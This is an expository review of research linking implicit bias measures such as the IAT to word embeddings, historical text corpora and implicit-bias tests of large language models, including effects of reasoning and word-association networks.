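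*Mail* readers were also almost five years older on average, and older people had higher scores. At the rate Lynott and colleagues estimated, age alone would account for about a fifth of the gap.

More importantly, people choose their newspapers. *Mail* readers were much more likely to say that immigration was too high, and this difference (d = 1.04) was over three times the difference in IAT scores, as one would expect if people pick a paper that agrees with them. Lynott and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that reading may then reinforce the bias that led people to the paper. Both groups' scores were also well above 0.65, which researchers sometimes treat as the threshold for a strong bias, so *Guardian* readers probably didn't get their negative associations mainly from the *Guardian*.

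### Neutral words in bad company

A person's beliefs about immigrants can affect both reading habits and IAT scores. To avoid this problem, Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, studied words that hardly anyone has beliefs about. People rate the verb "cause" as neutral, at 5.1 on a pleasantness scale from 1 to 9, but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain". Linguists call this tendency semantic prosody. If appearing with negative words is enough to give a word a negative implicit association, "cause" should have one.

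Hauser and Schwarz chose four neutral verbs that tend to appear with negative words (cause, commit, ease, peddle) and four that tend to appear with positive words (gain, guarantee, restore, provide). They also chose control verbs with matching pleasantness ratings but no such contrast in the words they appear with. Because the verbs do not form the pairs of opposed categories that the IAT requires, Hauser and Schwarz used evaluative priming instead. A verb appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, and then the participant judges as fast as possible whether the next item is positive or negative. A verb with negative associations should speed up judgments of negative items.

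In the first experiment, 78 students judged nouns such as "joy" and "greed". They recognised negative nouns 16 milliseconds faster after verbs that tend to appear with negative words than after verbs that tend to appear with positive words. They recognised positive nouns 26 milliseconds faster after the positive verbs than after the negative ones. The control verbs did not produce this pattern.

The second experiment used pictures of things such as kittens and cockroaches, so that the result couldn't depend on how often particular verbs and nouns occur together. Among 89 students, the differences were 46 milliseconds for negative pictures and 37 for positive ones. Openly positive and negative verbs had an effect of about the same size.

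Eight verbs is a small sample, and the statistical tests are a better basis for generalising to other students than to other verbs. The ratings were also not perfectly neutral. "Restore" scored 5.9, and with only four words in each group, a real difference in pleasantness could easily fail to reach significance. However, the control verbs had similar ratings and did not show the effect, which largely answers this objection.

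Hauser and Schwarz point out that they didn't change anybody's exposure to language, so implicit associations with these verbs could have shaped how people use them. Speakers may use "cause" for bad things because the word already sounds slightly negative to them. But each speaker must have acquired that impression somehow, and since causing things isn't unpleasant in itself, it most likely came from hearing how other people use the word.

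This makes the study better evidence that people learn from language than any correlation between text and attitudes to social groups. But the study's evidence is about verbs. People learn about race and gender from families, neighbourhoods, schools and screens, and the experiments don't show how much language adds to these.

### Experiments with exposure

Researchers can test directly whether people learn biases from language by randomly assigning them to be exposed to different language and then measuring their associations. Caliskan and Lewis found that researchers had rarely tried this with word statistics, partly because a short laboratory session may not contain enough language to change an association formed over years.

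Simpler kinds of exposure do have effects. Hauser and Schwarz cite experiments in which people came to like neutral words more after the words repeatedly appeared with positive ones, too briefly to be consciously perceived. Lynott and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Florian Arendt, in which emotional news reports about foreigners as criminals briefly strengthened people's association between foreigners and crime. Unemotional reports did not. Both kinds of report linked foreigners with crime, so the result is some evidence against the idea that co-occurrence alone is enough.

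Müller and colleagues came closer to the associations that embeddings measure by testing whether readers would notice associations that no single sentence states. To link Italians with admiration, they paired sentences from a collection of German news. One sentence might mention an Italian actor, and the other might describe an actor's performance as admirable. Neither sentence calls Italians admirable, but the word "actor" connects the two. Other pairs linked Italians with fear in the same way, through words such as "escalation", and a control set linked them with neither.

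To check that an embedding would register these links, Müller and colleagues removed all other mentions of Italians from the news collection, added one set of sentences and trained the embedding from scratch. They did this 100 times for each set. The typical scores followed the expected order, with the control set between admiration and fear.

They then randomly assigned 1,937 people to read 25 pairs from one of the sets and answer questions about how the text portrayed Italians and how admirable or frightening they seemed. The answers broadly agreed with the embedding scores. Because the assignment was random, the experiment can show that the text caused the differences in people's answers, which none of the studies of newspapers or children's books can do.

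The experiment still does not show that people acquire an implicit bias this way. Participants answered survey questions right after reading and never took an IAT. They were also unusually well educated volunteers, who may have read closely. They may not have made the indirect connection, either. "Escalation" is an alarming word on its own, so a sentence that puts an Italian next to it could make a reader uneasy even without the other sentence. Müller and colleagues could distinguish this effect from the indirect connection by using invented context words that have no meaning until the second sentence supplies one.

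### A trait of the person or a trace of the culture

If people absorb associations from language, an IAT score may reveal more about their surroundings than about their character. Lynott and colleagues interpreted their 2012 word counts this way, as a reflection of a "shallow linguistic environment". Arkes and Tetlock made a related criticism in 2004, asking whether the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson would "fail" the test. Someone can know a stereotype well, and respond quickly to it, without believing it or wishing anyone harm.

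Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg developed the idea further in 2017 under the name "the bias of crowds". An individual's IAT score often changes considerably from one occasion to the next, while the averages for whole places stay fairly stable. To explain this, they proposed that the test mostly measures associations that a person's situation brings to mind, and that the averages are stable because those situations persist. Consistent with this view, residents of American counties that depended more on slave labour in 1860 showed more implicit racial bias up to 156 years later.

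The language a person is using can be part of the situation. Lynott and colleagues cite an experiment by Danziger and Ward (2010) in which Arab Israelis showed a weaker preference for Arabs over Jews when they took the IAT in Hebrew than in Arabic. A fixed personal attitude would not depend on the language of the test.

Defenders of the IAT argue that an association people learned from outside is still their own. In *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen analysed data from 107,709 people in 158 samples. People's knowledge of how their culture regards a topic was related to their IAT scores, but their own stated attitudes accounted for this relationship. If the test measured cultural knowledge instead of personal attitudes, that knowledge should have predicted scores even after stated attitudes were taken into account. Nosek and Hansen argue that an association belongs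 to a person if it is in their mind and influences what they think, feel and do, wherever it came from. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, a review of research with the IAT, also cites experiments from the 1980s that found automatic race bias in people who sincerely believed in equality.

This seems to conflict with Bhatia and Walasek's finding that text predicts IAT scores even after accounting for stated preferences, but the difference in what the studies compared largely explains the conflict. Bhatia and Walasek compared averages across topics. A shared culture can explain why nearly everyone prefers one topic to another, but not why two people in the same culture score differently on the same topic, where their own attitudes may matter more. Bhatia and Walasek also conclude from the match between text and IAT scores that implicit attitudes come from the same mental processes as other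 judgments that language models of this kind predict. On that view, a person's association between a group and unpleasantness needs no more special explanation than the association between "plate" and "bowl".

The dispute over the IAT's validity also depends on whether researchers use the test to measure individuals or populations. Charlesworth and colleagues accept that psychologists still disagree about whether it measures differences between individuals well. They defend it as a measure of populations because, they say, average scores correlate moderately to strongly with meaningful outcomes. Comparisons with text mostly rely on such averages, so the test's unreliability for individuals matters little to them. It would matter much more in a study that tried to trace one person's bias to what that person had read.

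## Using text and language models to study human minds

Recruiting people for psychology experiments is slow and expensive, and people who have died can't take an IAT. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan therefore proposed that psychologists use the WEAT to screen suspected associations and, if further studies supported the method, to study earlier populations through old texts. They also suggested comparing groups by running the WEAT on large collections of each group's writing.

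Screening hypotheses requires the least accuracy, because psychologists will test the association on people anyway, and a false lead wastes one experiment. The greater danger is that someone abandons a good idea because the corpus contains no trace of it, which could easily happen because text predicts IAT scores only loosely. Comparing groups is harder because a score has to mean the same thing in every corpus, and van Loon and colleagues found that differences in how often names appear can distort the comparison. For past populations, researchers can only check the method against surviving records.

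In *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (2023), Caliskan made the more ambitious claim that the WEAT had validated the IAT. The agreement between the two tests suggests that the IAT measures something systematic, but it doesn't show whether that is a personal attitude or an effect of the person's surroundings.

### A century of census data and surveys

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared word embeddings with American records. They used one embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990 and another trained on Google News articles. They scored each occupation or adjective by how much closer it was to words for women than to words for men, and used common surnames to do the same for ethnic groups. The table shows how much variance (r²) these scores shared with each outside measure.

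| Outside measure | Shared variance |
|---|---|
| Share of women in each occupation, 2015 | 0.50 |
| Share of Hispanic workers in each occupation, 2010 | 0.28 |
| Share of Asian workers in each occupation, 2010 | 0.07 |
| People's ratings of 230 adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.10 |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.15 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.47 |
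| Online workers' stereotypes of occupations as male or female | 0.66 |

For gender, the fits are much better for jobs than for personality. A shared variance of 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3. The 0.47 figure is encouraging for historians because it concerns change over time, but it is based on at most 15 adjectives about one ethnic group.

A historical comparison also requires a score to mean the same thing in 1910 as in 1990. To test this, Garg and colleagues fitted a single line relating embedding scores to the share of women in each job across all the decades. The line accounted for 24% of the variance, and adding a separate term for each decade raised that figure only to 30%. A given score therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade. Throughout the period, even jobs with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men.

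Embedding scores might match people's stereotypes of occupations only because both follow the real workforce. Garg and colleagues therefore used the actual share of women in each job to predict the embedding scores and, separately, the online workers' ratings. The residuals, the parts these predictions left unexplained, correlated at 0.81. When people rate a job as more feminine than its workforce would suggest, its vector also tends to be closer to words for women than its workforce would suggest. This is better evidence than the raw fit that text contains stereotypes as well as facts, though it comes from present-day raters and a modern embedding.

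After these checks, Garg and colleagues looked for changes over the century. The associations between adjectives and gender shifted most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Historians already knew that the women's movement changed how people wrote about women, so the result is more useful as a sign that the method can date a change, which might help with changes that are less well documented.

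### Two hundred years of books

A WEAT can only find the stereotypes that researchers think of testing. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, avoided this by starting from a list of more than 600 traits and letting the embeddings determine which ones went with each group. They used embeddings of 850 billion words of English-language books, one for each decade from 1800 to 1999, and studied 14 groups, including men and women, rich and poor, and several racial and national groups. For each group and decade, they proceeded as follows:

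1. They listed words for the group, such as "European" and "Caucasian" for White people, and averaged each trait's cosine similarity to those words.
2. They subtracted the trait's average similarity to a comparison group, such as Black people.
3. They ranked the traits by this difference and took the top ten as the group's stereotype in that decade.
4. They averaged present-day ratings of how positive or negative those ten traits are.

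The traits changed quickly. On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits reappeared in the next decade's list. The tone changed much less, with no reliable trend for nine of the 14 groups. The top traits for Black people included "lonely" and "rebellious" in 1800 and "untidy" and "sluggish" in 1950, so new negative words replaced old ones. Only the stereotype of poor people became more positive, but it remained negative. The stereotype of fat people became more negative, changing from "jolly" and "merry" in 1850 to "negligent" and "immoral" in 1950.

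The way the lists are made helps explain why their content changes more than their tone. A top ten contains only the most extreme traits, and small differences decide the ranking. "Able", for example, has a cosine similarity of 0.04 to words for men and −0.02 to words for women. Slight shifts can reorder the top of the list while the rest of the ranking barely moves. Across all the traits with usable vectors, a group's associations in 1800 correlated at 0.82 with those in 1810 and at 0.52 with those in 1990. If most of the traits near the top are negative, the average stays negative whichever ten make the list. Some of the turnover may therefore be noise in the embeddings rather than a change in what writers thought.

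The stable tone conflicts with surveys of Princeton students, who became far less willing to endorse negative stereotypes. In 1933, 75% of them described Black Americans as lazy, and by the 2000s only 11% did. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students may have become reluctant to admit such views, a change that would not affect an indirect measure. Books also lag behind opinion, because they take years to write and print, publishers reissue old ones, and a book from 1980 may describe how people saw women in 1800. IAT data could help decide between these explanations, but the large series that shows race bias falling begins in 2007, after the book embeddings end.

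Words also change meaning. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman of 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. The association between "social" and "equality" weakened between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation. A reader unaware of the euphemism could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in equality. Charlesworth and colleagues chose groups whose names had kept fairly stable meanings. However, they had to rely on modern ratings of how positive each trait is, and "black" has a single vector for both the colour and the people.

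The most serious limit is that books record only the associations of people who got into print. By one estimate the Google Books collection holds 4% to 6% of all books ever published, and its authors probably came from a narrow class of society. Most of what it says about poor people in 1800 was presumably written by people who were not poor. Charlesworth and colleagues found similar results in a smaller collection with a better balance of fiction and non-fiction, but that collection also leaves out the views of people who never published anything. They therefore describe their results as the dominant stereotypes of written culture, which is a narrower claim than describing what a whole population thought.

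### Other languages, combined groups and images

Caliskan's group has also used embeddings to measure valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a word. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney and Caliskan scored words such as "loyalty" and "hatred" by how much closer they were to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The scores' correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 in seven sets of English embeddings, and the method also worked in six other languages and in historical English text.

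But people in different countries largely agree about such words. Their ratings correlate at 0.83 or more between any two of the seven languages, so a method could score well in all of them without detecting any cultural differences. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) found that the contrast between positive and negative was largely the same in English, Polish and French, and that many of the remaining differences in the comparisons with French involved plant names, technical terms and proper names. Researchers who want to compare groups need these remaining differences to be meaningful.

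Stereotypes of Black women may also differ from those of Black people or women in general. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024), Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, including Caliskan, placed each trait on two scales, one for race and one for gender, and counted the traits in each of the four resulting quadrants. The quadrant for White men contained 59% of the traits, and the one for Black women contained 5%.

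These percentages depend heavily on the embedding. In a smaller one trained on Wikipedia, Black women's share was 23%. With BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, White women had the largest share, 61%, and White men had 26%. The team also checked the method against labour statistics for 143 occupations. It got the share of occupations in each quarter about right, but it put only 57% of individual occupations in the correct quarter, which was not reliably better than chance on the team's test. Accuracy rose to 69% for occupations with a clear majority by race and gender. The method is therefore better at showing which groups dominate a body of text than at showing what people believe about a particular group, and even the dominant group can change with the model.

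For images, Steed and Caliskan replaced word vectors with the vectors that a computer vision model computes from pictures. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 15 such tests, which use about 200 images. According to Caliskan, the tests reproduced IAT results ranging from flowers and insects to race and gender. However, *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) linked many of the apparent biases about skin tone and weight in a model's early layers to simple features such as pixel brightness. A model can thus produce the expected score without representing the social group.

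Caliskan's group also examined image generators. When the researchers requested pictures of girls aged 12 to 18, a classifier flagged up to 73% of images from one generator and 42% from another as sexualised. The figure for boys never exceeded 9%. This is strong evidence of bias in the generators, and probably in the web images they were trained on, but the comparison does not measure what people associate with girls and boys.

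### Models trained on human feedback

Developers train a chat model on text and then adjust it, partly using people's judgments of its answers. Its output therefore reflects the text, the people who judged the answers and the developers' rules. An embedding is easier to interpret as a record of human associations, because researchers can name the corpus it was trained on.

Human feedback does not remove every association from a language model. In 2023, Caliskan gave the example of the Turkish sentences "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." The pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but ChatGPT translated the sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan and colleagues had reported the same pattern in translation software in 2016. The example resembles an indirect test because the request does not mention gender.

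Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned this idea into a systematic test. Companies often keep their models' internal vectors secret, so the test needs only a model's answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of such methods, adds that the vectors inside large models are also hard to interpret. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and asks it to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

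bias = (share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no bias, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time. In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were in science and mathematics, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

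Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using more than 33,000 prompts. They found bias in 19 of the 21. Yet GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For instance, when a question about social groups didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method in English and Spanish on seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. None of the models showed bias against transgender people when asked directly, but most of their word association scores did.

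This resembles the gap between people's stated opinions and their IAT scores, but the model's task differs from the IAT. The model receives the whole list at once, and nobody measures its speed. It may also treat the prompt as a puzzle in which the words must fall into two neat groups, so that a slight preference produces a perfectly sorted list. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", a score of 1. Bai and colleagues note that people show this bias too, but far less absolutely. A model's score may therefore show the direction of an association but greatly exaggerate its strength.

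In their 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues reported that the prompt test correlated with embedding measures but better predicted the models' decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a management workshop. This makes the test a good way to study models, which was its purpose, but not a better measure of people's biases.

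### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai's test to four model families with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had previously produced consistent bias, and ran each test 50 times.

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
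|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for the OpenAI and Claude models and made no reliable difference to the other two. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it compares two different models, while Claude and Gemini have a setting that turns reasoning on or off. A psychologist who used Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in for people would have found a strong or weak bias depending on that setting, and would have had no obvious reason to treat either result as the human value.

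Apsel and Jones used the neutral verbs from Hauser and Schwarz's experiments to test whether a model without reasoning resembles a person's quick associations and a model with reasoning resembles considered opinions. The models linked verbs like "cause" with negative words and verbs like "restore" with positive ones, as people do, but reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the four model families. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers trained into the models, and that developers had no reason to correct a bias against "cause".

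The pattern across stereotypes fits this explanation. Reasoning had its largest effect on the association between race and guilt, which is widely recognised as harmful, and almost no effect on skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses. Models may therefore be less useful to psychologists for studying prejudice, which developers have tried especially hard to correct, than for studying subjects that nobody has tried to correct.

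### People and models on the same task

Bai and colleagues warned against comparing their scores directly with human IAT results. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using a task that people and models can do in the same way. An existing dataset contained the first three words that came to people's minds in response to each of about 12,000 cue words, with 100 repetitions per cue. A matching dataset contained responses to the same cues from Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku.

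Abramski and colleagues turned each set of answers into a network, with stronger links between words that people or models paired more often. They then activated a word such as "woman" and let the activation spread along the links, with each word keeping half and passing on the rest. If more activation reached "doctor" from "man" than from "woman", the network had a gender bias. They tested five pairs of gender words with 50 stereotypically male or female adjectives.

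All four networks contained gender stereotypes, and the human one had the strongest. On other subjects the models often differed from people in direction as well as strength:

- "Muslim" had relatively negative associations for people and more positive ones in all three models.
- People showed almost no bias between sexual orientations, while all three models did.
- "African" had negative associations in the human network and in all three models.
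- For all eight emotions tested, from anger to trust, Llama3's difference between Democrats and Republicans ran opposite to people's.

Abramski and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to correct some biases pushed them in the opposite direction. No single adjustment would make models' answers match people's, because the errors vary by subject and by model. A hundred answers from one model are also not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. Haiku's network had about 65,000 links and Llama3's had 547,000, compared with 317,000 for people. The human data have limits too, since free association is not a timed test and the network pools everyone's answers.

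Psychologists can still use a model to find associations to test on people, much as Caliskan and colleagues proposed for the WEAT. But a model is a poor choice for comparing populations or studying the past, because its answers do not come from any identifiable group. Some of its biases may not come from people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new ones of their own.

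Language models may also make future text harder to use. Abramski and colleagues cite evidence that people absorb biases from the models they use, and warn of a cycle in which models and people reinforce each other's biases. As models write more of the text on the web, new crawls will contain more sentences that no person wrote. Researchers who want a record of human associations may have to rely on older collections, or on text whose authors they can identify.
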